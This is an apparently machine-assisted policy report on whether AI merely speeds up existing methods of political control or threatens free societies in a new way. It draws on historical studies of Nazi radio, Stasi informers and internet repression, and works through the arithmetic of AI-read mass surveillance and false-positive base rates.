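# Does AI Speed Up Existing Trends in Political Control, or Threaten Free Societies in a New Way?

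## What the question asks, and what would count as a new kind of risk

Rulers have used print, the telegraph, radio, police files and the internet to watch populations, persuade them and coerce those who resisted, and their opponents have turned most of the same tools against them. Rulers can now also use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do tasks which used to need human judgement. Some scholars expect AI to make familiar methods of political control cheaper and faster, much as earlier technologies did. Others, including the head of a leading AI company, expect it to remove limits that have so far held back every ruler, such as the need for many people to watch a population or for soldiers willing to shoot.

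### The systems at issue

People use "AI" for several things that differ a good deal in what they could do for a ruler. A language model is an AI system that can read, write and classify text on request. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text until it predicts well how a passage continues, then train it further to follow instructions. Language models matter politically because of the range of tasks they can do. One model can translate a letter, summarise a speech, sort a million messages by their attitude to a president and draft a reply to each. Older software could search those messages for a forbidden word, but a careful writer could get past it by avoiding the word.

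An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps with tools and little supervision. Usually a language model sits at its centre. The model produces a plan, calls a tool such as a web browser or a database, takes in the result, and goes round again until it has finished the task or failed at it. A language model on its own helps an official who asks it something. An agent can do a stretch of the official's job. (Much of what police forces buy as AI is narrower than either: a facial recognition system compares a face on camera with a database of faces, and does nothing else.)

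In this report, "advanced AI" means systems, not yet built, that match or surpass top human experts in the work on which political power depends, such as policing, intelligence analysis, administration and military planning. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) instead uses "artificial general intelligence" for a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on many different kinds of mental work. The first definition is more useful here because a system could prove hard theorems and still be unable to run a tax office or a garrison.

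### Free societies and the narrow corridor

A free society is one in which law, elections, rights and independent groups can restrain those who rule. An autocracy is a government whose rulers voters cannot remove in free elections. Because the definition of a free society depends entirely on restraint, it matters where restraint comes from. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson give an influential answer in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*. MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty* explains the book's argument, with comments from Acemoglu.

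Acemoglu and Robinson hold that liberty starts with freedom from violence, intimidation and demeaning treatment. People need a state for that, because without one they are at the mercy of their neighbours, or of rigid customs that keep the peace by restricting everybody. But a state strong enough to protect people can also oppress them. The state becomes despotic if society is too weak to restrain it, and cannot protect anyone if society is too strong. Acemoglu and Robinson call the balance between these outcomes the narrow corridor. Borrowing Thomas Hobbes's word for the state, they call a state inside the corridor a shackled Leviathan, and the states on either side despotic and absent Leviathans.

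Staying inside the corridor takes constant effort, because state and society both have to keep growing stronger. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who tells Alice that she must run to stay in the same place. Advisor Perspectives' *What is Good Government, and Why Is It So Rare and Precious?* (2020) reproduces their warning that if society slows down, the shackled Leviathan "can turn quickly into a despotic one".

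Acemoglu traces liberty to people who mobilise and defend it, rather than to checks and balances or clever constitutional design. Liberal Currents' *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty* argues that a state stays shackled because of norms, such as a readiness to protest against abuses, and bodies such as legislatures that help citizens and private groups hold the state to its own law. Constitutional limits describe a shackled state but don't explain what keeps it that way. If that is right, a country could keep its constitution word for word and still leave the corridor because its people had lost the power to enforce it.

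Bullock and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They describe free institutions as a "meta-stable" balance, which survives small shocks but not large ones, and they count technology among the outside forces that can disturb it. AI could strengthen a state's surveillance and control, or it could equip private actors so well that the state loses control. Most of the argument about political control concerns despotic states, but weak states are also relevant because a company that captures a government can end up ruling like one.

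Democracies also face this danger. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) distinguishes authoritarianism as a type of regime from authoritarianism as a set of practices, which technology can assist under any regime. A police department in a democracy can adopt such a practice while elections continue.

### The two claims

The accelerant claim is that AI makes existing methods of political control cheaper and faster without changing what limits them. The strongest argument for it is roughly that rulers have always wanted to know who opposes them, and successive technologies have made it cheaper to find out, but rulers have still needed money, officials who act on what they learn, and at least grudging cooperation from the population. On this view, AI faces the same limits because its use depends on budgets, ministries, courts and the habits of the people who use it.

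The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the general theory behind this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They argue that a long causal chain separates an advance in AI capabilities from any effect on society. Benefits and harms arise when somebody deploys a system, which gives people and institutions many chances to intervene. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so improving its design cannot remove them. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who compare AI with older social technologies such as markets and bureaucracies, also expect continuity.

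AI can do harm even if it only speeds up existing trends. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to electricity and point out that powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have had social effects that nobody could predict. According to the theory of the corridor, if AI strengthens the state and does little for society, a free society can fail through methods that secret police already used in the last century. AI may also strengthen society. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) sketches a hopeful scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' statements and examine their expenses, work that used to take more time and expertise than most people had.

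The difference-in-kind claim is that AI removes limits on political control that earlier technologies left in place. The best case for it starts from the fact that past rulers, however well equipped, ruled through other people. They needed clerks to keep files, informers to report on others, and soldiers to guard the streets. People tire, gossip, take bribes, feel pity and sometimes refuse, so rulers have had to keep many of them content. AI that could do the work of clerks, informers and soldiers would end that dependence. Constitutions provide no substitute for the restraint it placed on rulers, because no one ever had to write that restraint into law.

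Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the most prominent holder of this view. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained human professionals would be more likely to object to, and that an AI surveillance system could infer the innermost details of every citizen's life from widely available information. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, an earlier essay of his names four technologies that autocracies could use against their own citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, AI-powered mass surveillance, personalised propaganda over years, and AI advice on strategy. Surveillance and propaganda have long histories, so anyone who calls the AI versions new in kind needs to explain what has changed. Amodei also builds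 the systems he warns about, which gives him inside knowledge and a commercial stake in people's beliefs about how powerful they are. Tom Davidson and colleagues have worked out the argument about soldiers and officials in more detail, and Bullock and his colleagues raise the related worry that a state might need its citizens less.

### Degree, kind and the price of watching

A change in degree is not cleanly separate from a change in kind, because a large enough fall in cost can change what is possible.

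The Stasi, the political police of communist East Germany, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants towards the end, by Page's figures. That was roughly one watcher for every 60 of the country's 16 million or so inhabitants. Page identifies cost as the system's notable limitation. Listening to every citizen around the clock, in three eight-hour shifts, would have taken 48 million people, three times the population. No budget could have paid for that, because the listeners would have had to come from those 16 million people. Page worries that a totalitarian state could assign one AI agent to every citizen. Surveillance would then be limited by computing power and electricity instead of by the number of people available to listen.

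An AI system that listens to everyone does the informer's job for less money, so its method differs from older surveillance only in degree. But what it lets a ruler achieve looks different in kind, since no amount of money could have bought universal listening before. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about such a system and still disagree about whether it is new, because one is judging the method and the other the result.

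AI counts as a difference in kind only if the fall in cost it brings removes a limit on rulers that earlier inventions left in place. Lower cost alone doesn't qualify, or the telegraph and the photocopier would have been new kinds of risk too. Even listening to everyone might not meet that condition. A state that hears everything still needs people to judge which alarms are real and to make arrests. If those people remain scarce, or able to refuse, the old limit still holds at a later stage.

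### Four tests

Breaking the question into parts that evidence can help answer is more useful than arguing over whether to call the risk new. The four tests below are this report's own.

1. Does AI remove a limit that earlier technologies left standing?
2. Do the measured effects of AI depart from the earlier trend?
3. Would the means that ended earlier regimes still work?
4. Would the remedies that worked before still work?

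The test about limits has to cover the whole chain from gathering information to using force, because AI may move a shortage of labour from one stage to another without removing it. If a system flags a hundred thousand suspects and human officers must check each one, the shortage has moved from surveillance to policing. If another AI system does the checking, and a third carries out the penalty by freezing a bank account, it is hard to say where any shortage remains.

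Measuring departures from a trend requires a baseline, an estimate of what rulers would have managed with the cameras, databases and police they already had. It can also lead people to assume, wrongly, that a gradual change cannot be a new kind of change. *AI as Normal Technology*, the original essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, relies heavily on slow diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into ordinary use by organisations. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that impacts may well be gradual at first, but that this does not make the technology continuous with its predecessors. The objection is logically sound, since a limit on rulers' power can disappear slowly, over thirty years for example. However, it gives no positive reason to think that AI is new in kind, and measurements can only cover systems that already exist.

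Regimes have ended through strikes and mass protest, splits among the rulers, soldiers refusing to fire, and defeat in war. The test about how regimes end is the most serious of the four, because a free society that slips into autocracy has usually been able to hope for a way back. Acemoglu told MIT News that the longer a despotic state exists, "the more self-reinforcing it becomes". AI might reinforce it further. It could do serious damage without closing off every way a regime can end. A regime that could survive any protest and fall only to a foreign army would already be far more secure than most dictatorships have been.

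The remedies in the last test are warrants, courts, elections, a free press and control over budgets, along with new institutions built when old ones fall short. Bullock and colleagues note that democratic states responded to the mass politics of the industrial age with social insurance and formal collective bargaining. A remedy can fail because it comes too late or because it applies in the wrong place. Amodei gives an example of the second kind of failure from American law, which lets the government buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. This gap is older than AI, but it mattered less when mass analysis revealed little, and AI makes the same purchase far more revealing. The example could support either claim, because the protection has weakened but Amodei proposes to repair it with an ordinary law that closes the gap.

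The answers can differ. AI might remove a limit in principle while every measured effect stays on trend, because no government has yet used AI to exceed it. Effects might also jump while every limit holds, in which case AI would greatly speed up existing trends without creating a new kind of risk.

### A position in between

Many people will want to take the intermediate position that present systems accelerate old trends, while advanced AI would be a new kind of risk. Bullock and colleagues come close to this when they call artificial general intelligence both a continuation of the digital revolution and a potential "step-change" in what states and societies can do.

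Narayanan and Kapoor distrust compromises of this sort. They argue that their own view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon far surpasses human beings, rest on different accounts of how technology affects society, and that mixing the two risks an inconsistent hodgepodge. The warning applies to anyone who believes that institutions will slow AI down when that belief is reassuring and drops the belief otherwise. It applies less to a claim about the order of events. Narayanan and Kapoor say that parts of their framework may eventually need revision, beyond the horizon for which anyone can usefully prepare, and they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

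The intermediate position has a different weakness. It is hard to refute because every study of today's systems, whether reassuring or alarming, is compatible with it. To make the position useful, its defenders have to name the limit that advanced AI would remove and explain why budgets, ministries and courts, which slow present systems, would not also slow advanced AI.

If AI only speeds up existing trends in political control, governments can rely mainly on stronger versions of the protections they already have, and correct them as harms come to light. But if AI removes the limits on political control, the protections have to be in place before the AI systems are, because a free society may lose the power to correct its mistakes afterwards.

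## The historical record: what print, radio, secret-police files and the internet did to political freedom

The claim that AI speeds up existing trends in political control is true only if such trends exist. For a long time, the evidence for them consisted mostly of essays about whether inventions favour rulers or the people they rule. More recently, economists and political scientists have measured the effects of a few of these inventions in places where the surviving records allow a fair comparison.

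### Do some technologies favour tyranny?

Ten weeks after Hiroshima, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Muskets and rifles had made popular uprisings a serious threat, while tanks, battleships and bombers favoured the state. Since only three or four countries could build an atomic bomb, Orwell expected two or three super-states that could not conquer one another or be overthrown by their own subjects. He thought the bomb would intensify trends already a dozen years old, an early version of the argument that technology speeds up existing political change. But he feared the result would be an epoch "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity", with tyrannies that nobody could remove.

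Orwell's forecast was wrong about stability. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that he did not foresee what happens when a super-state collapses. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons when it broke up in 1991, and they did nothing to hold it together. Orwell's rule accounts for the cost of making a weapon but not for whether a ruler can use it at home.

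In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), the historian Lewis Mumford divided technology since the late Stone Age into two kinds. He called small-scale tools democratic because the craftsman or farmer who uses them stays in charge. Authoritarian technology began with the first kings, who organised labourers, soldiers and scribes into what Mumford called human machines. These were powerful but brittle, because villages resisted them, a break in the chain of command could halt them, and the people in them had purposes of their own. Mumford argued that automation had removed this weakness by freeing the system from its human parts, which he called "resistant, sometimes actively disobedient servomechanisms".

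That is essentially the difference-in-kind claim, and Mumford made it far too early. Twenty years later the East German political police still depended on a vast number of human parts. His categories are also hard to apply. He grouped computers with nuclear bombs and space rockets as the work of modern pyramid builders, whereas the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool predicted in 1983 that networked computers would be the printing presses of the twenty-first century. If two serious scholars can put the same machine on opposite sides, the sorting doesn't predict much. (Mumford did say that he was giving a warning rather than a prediction.)

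Pool's book, *Technologies of Freedom*, is the hopeful one in the group. Technology Liberation Front's *Ithiel de Sola Pool’s “Technologies of Freedom” Turns 30* (2013) quotes his view that electronic technology is "conducive to freedom" and that only "political errors" could make computer networks less free than the printing press. He meant legal errors. Kirkus Reviews' *Technologies of Freedom* describes the three models he found in American law: the constitution protects print from regulation, telephone and postal companies must serve everyone fairly, and the government regulates broadcasters on the ground that airwaves are scarce. Pool feared that as text moved onto wires and airwaves, the rules for broadcasting would come to cover it. He drew up ten guidelines to prevent this, including that anyone may publish at will and that the government should not concern itself with what people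 use a line for.

The law professor Glen Robinson (1984), in *Book Review*, found the mechanism vague. Pool seemed to treat regulation as a disease that spreads by contact, though American press freedom had grown stronger as radio and television matured. Pool's argument has a larger gap when applied to political control. His optimism rested on courts that take free speech seriously, as he acknowledged, and a ruler who faces no such courts can deliberately make the political errors Pool described.

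In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025), Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, credits the press with breaking the medieval Catholic Church's near-monopoly on the written word. But Pool reckoned that it took five hundred years of struggle to win the right to print without a licence or a censor, and only a few countries won it. Stanley argues that law and design can offset a technology's political leanings. Copying machines helped Soviet dissidents spread forbidden texts, but manufacturers can build in marks that link a printout to a machine and even to its operator. Broadcast television suits a despot, but democracies restrained it with independent control and rules that protected competition. In 2022, when only a few giant companies could build language models, Stanley thought they looked like Orwell's tank. By August 2025, he had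 some hope that they would end up more like muskets, because more developers had entered the field and useful models could run on a person's own computer.

### Radio in Germany before and after January 1933

Orwell remarked that radio had insulated nations from one another, though people had once expected it to bring them together. Researchers can measure radio's effect inside one country by studying Germany, because control over what listeners heard there changed abruptly twice.

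Until 1929 German radio avoided politics. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, then began broadcasting political news slanted in its own favour, and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party took control of radio. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses these two changes as a natural experiment. It calculates reception in 958 districts and 1,391 cities from the location, frequency and power of each transmitter and a model of how terrain weakens a signal, then compares how the Nazi vote changed in places with stronger and weaker reception.

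Radio reduced the Nazi vote while the democratic government controlled the content. Adena and colleagues estimate that the party would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930 without radio, instead of 18.2. The effect reversed within five weeks once the Nazis had control. Hitler, who had never spoken on the radio before, spoke 16 times before the election of March 1933. His party won 43.9 per cent of the vote, compared with an estimated 41.0 per cent without radio.

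The Nazis had little access to radio before Hitler became chancellor, although Joseph Goebbels, his propaganda minister, claimed in 1933 that they could not have taken power without it. Nazi officials had appeared on the radio only four times in the previous ten years, and Hitler took office through a miscalculated bargain among conservative politicians. Radio explains about a quarter of the party's gain between the November election and the one in March, when the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings. A shift of three or four percentage points can matter a great deal in a close contest, but it is far smaller than mass hypnosis would produce.

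The Weimar government had made the takeover easier in the second half of 1932 by centralising the regional broadcasting companies under the Interior Ministry and ordering every station to carry a daily "Government Hour". Hitler's ministers inherited this arrangement a few months later, which shows that a government that builds a means of persuasion to defend democracy can't choose who will control it next.

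Later propaganda had different effects in different places. Adena and colleagues found that exposure to Nazi radio increased both deportations of Jews before 1942, most of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans, and anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. The effect was strongest in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which they measured partly by pogroms during the Black Death of 1348–1350. In towns with a sizable Jewish community and no such history, exposure reduced both deportations and letters. This backlash suggests that the broadcasts changed minds, in one direction or the other. If they had only signalled that violence would go unpunished, they should not have reduced it anywhere.

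### The Stasi and its informers

Radio let a government speak to millions of people at once, but it could not report what they said in reply. East Germany used people for that. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that the Stasi had around 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, or 0.5 and 0.84 per cent of the population. The staff was large even by Eastern Bloc standards. Employees and informers together made up about one person in 75, a slightly smaller share than the one in 60 implied by Page's totals. Either figure can serve as the benchmark for surveillance by people.

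Informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues at regular secret meetings with a Stasi officer. The Stasi preferred quiet methods to open violence. The state might use a file to refuse a student a university place or block a worker's promotion. Officers also spread half-true stories to ruin people's reputations. The relatives of those targeted often suffered too.

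The damage is hard to measure because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already restless or distrustful. Lichter and colleagues addressed this by comparing counties on either side of district borders. East German districts had no lawmaking powers and carried out orders from Berlin, but each district's Stasi office decided for itself how to watch its territory, so informer density could change sharply at a border while other policies stayed the same. To isolate the part of each county's density that came from district strategy, the researchers used the average density of the other counties in its district.

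They then followed East Germans who had taken part in a household survey in 1990. Where informer density was one standard deviation higher, only about 14 more informers per 10,000 inhabitants, trust in strangers was a tenth of a standard deviation lower, monthly income was 84 euros lower, and people spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. People there were also less interested in politics and less inclined to vote. The survey measured trust in 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after the Stasi had disappeared. The effect on trust is small for any one person, but remarkably long-lasting. It also weakens people's readiness to act together, which Acemoglu and Robinson think keeps a state shackled.

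It is hard to say how far this result applies to surveillance by machine, because Lichter and colleagues measured the effect of the Stasi's whole method, which centered on betrayal by people one knew. A camera or a program that reads messages might frighten people without making them suspect their friends. It might also do less lasting harm to trust while giving the state more information.

The Stasi's surveillance did not save the East German regime. Dissent grew through the 1980s, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989. Protesters occupied Stasi offices across the country before officers could destroy all the files.

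### From internet freedom to digital repression

Around 2010 many observers expected the internet to do for citizens what Pool had hoped it would. People could publish without a printing press or broadcasting licence and organise a protest on a phone, as the 2011 protests in Tunisia and Egypt seemed to show. The Belfer Center's *Repression Technology*, an announcement for a seminar on Syria, describes how observers celebrated social media as a new way to voice dissatisfaction and coordinate dissent. It also raises the objection that came to dominate research, that governments still decide who can get online.

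The hope was partly right. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 with data on the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary browsing. The surveys covered 2,232 regions, so the researchers could test whether opinion changed as 3G reached each one. On average, approval of the government fell as mobile internet access grew. Access also helped to expose real corruption. After scandals such as the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, people in regions with 3G came to see their governments as more corrupt. The working-paper version reports that approval rose in the few least corrupt countries, as one would expect if people were learning something true.

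The effect was stronger where the government censored newspapers and television, but it disappeared where the government censored the internet itself. Censoring countries differ from others in many ways, and people there may hesitate to criticise the government to a pollster, so censorship may not explain the whole gap. Still, the pattern fits the idea that rulers could neutralise the internet by censoring it. A government's loss of approval also doesn't necessarily make a country freer. In Europe, according to *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, incumbent parties lost votes as 3G spread, anti-establishment populists gained votes, and the rest of the opposition gained none.

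The political scientist Anita Gohdes compared the Syrian government's documented daily killings with nationwide internet outages between March 2011 and September 2013. *Research Shows Internet Shutdowns and State Violence Go Hand in Hand* (2015), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes her finding that killings rose just before and during the outages. She interpreted the blackouts as a military tactic, a much worse use of network control than censorship.

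*Repression Technology*, a later study by Gohdes (2020), separated targeted killings from indiscriminate ones. It used supervised text classification, in which a program learns from records labelled by people and then sorts the rest. Areas with more internet access saw more targeted killing, while areas with little access saw more indiscriminate violence. The likely reason is that the network was useful to both sides. Reviewing Gohdes's later book, *Repression in the Digital Age*, abuaardvark explains that a shutdown makes it harder for activists to coordinate and publicise violence, but also deprives the regime of intelligence about its opponents. A regime that cannot identify its opponents tends to attack anyone who might be one.

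These results are correlations from a civil war. The government did not cut access at random, and the fighting may have affected both the network and the killing. Many deaths also went unrecorded, and Gohdes (2014) warned that access to information affects what outsiders learn about a killing. She estimated the number of unrecorded deaths from the overlap between separate lists of victims, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

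### What recurs, and what limits remained

Control of the medium explains more of this record than its design does. German radio weakened the Nazis under one group of controllers and strengthened them under the next, though people had the same kind of receivers at home. Design still matters because it determines how much power comes with control of the medium. A few transmitters serving a whole country give whoever controls them more power than thousands of printing presses would, and Orwell was right to that extent. The early internet looked more like the presses. But Gohdes (2024), in *Repression in the Digital Age*, describes the digital infrastructure of Syria and Iran as highly centralised, and in such a country a ministry can control the internet much as it once controlled the airwaves.

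Neither governments nor their opponents have kept an advantage without effort. Dissidents used office copiers as printing presses, and the internet let people get round newspaper censorship until governments learned to censor the internet too. The Nazis reversed the effect of radio in five weeks because they already controlled the state and the equipment was in place, whereas a government's opponents usually have to find a new channel first. This record gives some support to the claim that AI speeds up existing trends, since each technology made watching, persuading or organising easier for somebody and the gains went mostly to whoever controlled it, but it does not show a steady drift towards tyranny.

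Several limits on political control remained despite all of these technologies. Propaganda still depended on what listeners already believed, and in some German towns it backfired. Surveillance still needed staff, though machine reading may now reduce that need, and rulers still needed officials and police willing to act on the files. In Syria, the government could not silence its opponents online without losing the ability to monitor them.

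That last limit may already be weakening without much help from AI. During Iran's internet blackout in 2019, protesters who had lost secure messaging had to rely on state-controlled apps without end-to-end encryption, which stops anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. A government with its own domestic network can cut people off from the world and still see what they write. The other three limits all depend on human judgement, either the audience's or that of the ruler's own staff.

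### What the past cannot settle

Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* argues that AI surveillance has no real historical precursors, and that the Stasi's network and the FBI's paper index cards look archaic beside it. Its strongest reason is that AI can analyse the content of communications and answer complicated questions about a person's movements, which used to take human analysts. That difference is real, but every technology in this history was once new, and neither the permanent tyranny that Orwell feared nor Mumford's obedient machine arrived when predicted. Past false alarms are a reason to ask for a precise account of what has changed, though they are weak evidence that nothing has changed.

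No government in these studies could replace its eavesdroppers, clerks and policemen with machines. The evidence therefore comes only from rulers who needed many people, and it can't show what would happen if they needed few. This doesn't mean that AI will remove the need. But anyone who says the old limits will hold has to explain why they would hold against AI, and pointing out that they survived radio is only a small part of such an explanation.

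In slides from 2019, Guriev and colleagues noted that most studies of the internet's political effects cover a single country or setting. Researchers often need such a setting to separate cause from coincidence, but it also makes the measured effects harder to generalise. Figures such as four percentage points of the vote in 1930, or 84 euros a month after the Stasi, give a sense of scale for judging claims about AI, but they are not forecasts.

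The evidence is also biased toward regimes that fell. Lichter and colleagues could count informers county by county because the East German state had collapsed and protesters had saved its files. Regimes that stay in power rarely open their secret-police archives, so the best-documented surveillance systems are disproportionately ones that failed to protect their rulers.

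## The arithmetic of watching everyone: falling costs and persistent errors

Secret police in the last century could collect far more than they could read. In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari estimates that the Securitate, communist Romania's political police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers at its height and still could not keep track of everyone all the time. Together they made up roughly one Romanian in 50, a larger share than the Stasi had in East Germany. Khalid Bencherif, writing on Global Voices, repeats Harari's similar point that the Soviet KGB lacked the staff to read millions of reports a day, and adds that the dust in the archive was "itself a form of freedom". Hiring more people did not fully solve the problem, because a bigger secret police needed yet more agents to spy on its own agents, according to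 a line from Harari's book *Nexus* quoted in SuperSummary's study guide of the same name.

Harari expects machines to take over surveillance, with phones, cameras, microphones and drones collecting the information and AI analysing it. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine, he extends the idea from the police to whole governments. He suggests that central Soviet officials had more information than they could process, whereas AI systems tend to improve with more of it. He presents this as a hypothesis and raises an objection himself, that AI also makes serious mistakes and a dictatorship has no mechanism for correcting them.

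Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, distinguishes surveillance from spying. Surveillance shows where people go, whom they meet and what they buy, while spying reveals what they say. Phones, bank cards and apps made surveillance cheap years ago, because a computer can sort locations and purchases without understanding them. Spying stayed expensive because a person still had to listen. Schneier predicted in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) that AI would remove this limit, and he makes the same case in *AI and Spying* (2026).

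Once software can summarise conversations, an official can ask who has discussed a subject in the past month, whether somebody told a suspect to do what he did, or who plans to attend a protest. The official can also map an organisation by finding a person who gives similar instructions to several others, then tracing whom those people pass the instructions on to. If the state has saved the conversations, the official can ask the same questions about last year, without starting from a suspect. Text is much less useful when nobody can interpret it. Google once planned to choose advertisements based on the contents of people's emails but later gave this up. Schneier thinks this was almost certainly because keywords revealed so little.

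### The price of reading a country

Suppose a country has 100 million people, each of whom produces 10,000 words a day in messages, emails, calls and conversation. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, the daily output of 12 people. To read everything, the state would need about 8.3 million readers working every day of the year. That is one inhabitant in 12, at least five times the share of East Germans who worked or informed for the Stasi.

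Companies price language models by the token, a fragment of a word. English text averages about 1.3 tokens per word, so the country produces about 1.3 trillion tokens a day. In October 2026, CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* listed GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, at 10 cents per million tokens of input. OpenAI's *Pricing* listed the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra at $2 and the flagship GPT-6 Astra at $10.

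| Model | Price per million tokens read | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $130,000 | $47 million |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 | $2.6 million | $950 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $13 million | $4.7 billion |

OpenAI charges half as much for work that can wait, which would cut the cheapest reading to $65,000 a day. It also charges for the text a model writes, but a 100-token note on every inhabitant would add only $5,000 a day with Luna. If the human readers earned $10,000 a year each, a low guess for many countries, they would cost $83 billion a year. That is nearly 90 times as much as the mid-range model and more than 1,700 times as much as the cheap one. The assumption about how much people say hardly affects this comparison, because doubling the words would double both the readers and the tokens needed.

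Searching past conversations costs more than the daily price implies. To put a new question to a full year of them, the state would have to pay Luna's $47 million again. It could search the daily notes instead for about $365,000, but that search would miss any remark that didn't seem important enough to record on the day.

These prices cover only reading the text. The state must first collect it, and end-to-end encryption keeps many messages out of its reach. Most face-to-face conversation leaves no record. Schneier points out that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are always listening but that the companies aren't yet saving the conversations. Collection also requires equipment. Bencherif cites a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, which found that 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance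 systems, including cameras, number-plate readers and control rooms. For governments spending on that scale, reading the text could be one of the smaller expenses.

Speech costs more to process than text on some models. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 50 cents per million tokens of audio and 25 cents per million tokens of text, and a recording usually takes more tokens than its transcript. Storage would cost almost nothing if the state kept only text, because the whole country's words would come to about six terabytes a day, which fits on one large hard drive. The list prices for processing apply only if a supplier is willing to take the job. A government that runs a freely available model on its own machines doesn't need a willing supplier, but it has to buy the machines.

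None of this restores the old limit on how much a government can read. A government that already holds its population's communications can now have AI read them all for less than many governments spend on a few aircraft, which no earlier technology allowed. It still has to interpret the results and act on them, and the cheapest model may not be good enough to help much with either.

### The calibration dilemma

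In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (April 2026), public administration and political science scholars Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that rulers cannot rely on AI to identify threats. A system that tries to predict who will cause trouble gives each person a score, and someone has to decide what score is high enough for the police to act. A low threshold flags many harmless people (false positives), while a high one misses real threats (false negatives). They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and Anastasopoulos says in the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”* that "there's no perfect setting."

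Both errors harm the regime politically. Punishing harmless people angers them and their families, while opponents the police miss are free to organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore expect "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control around sensitive moments, meets a backlash, and abruptly loosens it again.

Their main example is China. Since March 2022 its internet regulator has required large platforms to register details of any recommendation algorithm that could affect public opinion or mobilise people, and a major change can trigger a security review. Beijing therefore supervises the settings of these systems as well as their results. Local officials, whom Beijing judges on stability, have strong reasons to stop protests and petitions before they start. When they target too many people and the public reacts, Beijing issues new guidance and tries to limit the damage.

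In their account, the clearest case of whiplash came at the end of China's zero-covid policy. The Health Code system gave each person a green, yellow or red status, and a change of colour could stop someone from travelling or leaving home. Some people received red codes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned codes red to keep customers of troubled rural banks from travelling to a protest. That October, banners attacking the surveillance state appeared on a bridge in Beijing, and in November crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. The government announced a sweeping relaxation of the policy on 7 December and later punished some of the protesters.

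This is weaker evidence for the dilemma than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest. The Health Code estimated people's risk of infection, not their loyalty. Many of the protesters objected to the lockdowns themselves and would have done so even if every code had been correct. The economy was also under strain. If the reports are right, the Henan officials deliberately used the system to stop particular people, so that case was not a calibration error. The episode does show a different weakness in automated control, since a rigid rule applied to everyone can give millions of strangers the same grievance at the same time.

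### One correct flag in a hundred

The statistical part of the argument is stronger. It depends on the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait a system is meant to detect. When the base rate is very low, even an accurate system flags far more harmless people than threats, because harmless people vastly outnumber threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are dangerous. It would catch most of the ten and falsely flag about 10,000 others.

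The same thing happens in a country the size of China or India. Suppose there are a billion people, one in 10,000 is a real threat, and the system flags 99 per cent of the threats and 1 per cent of everyone else. It catches 99,000 of the 100,000 threats but also flags about 10 million harmless people, so only about 1 per cent of the people it flags are threats.

A short formula gives the same answer and makes other cases easy to check:

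odds that a flag is right = odds before the flag × (share of threats flagged ÷ share of others flagged)

Before the scan, the odds that any given person is a threat are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by 99, to about 1 to 101. A flagged person is therefore about a hundred times more likely than average to be a threat, but threats are so rare that the flag is still nearly always wrong.

A large state could handle ten million false flags. If each officer works 2,000 hours a year and spends an hour on each file, about 5,000 officers could review them all within a year. Investigating every flagged person for a week would take about 200,000 officers. At the Stasi's staffing level, a country of a billion people would have more than five million.

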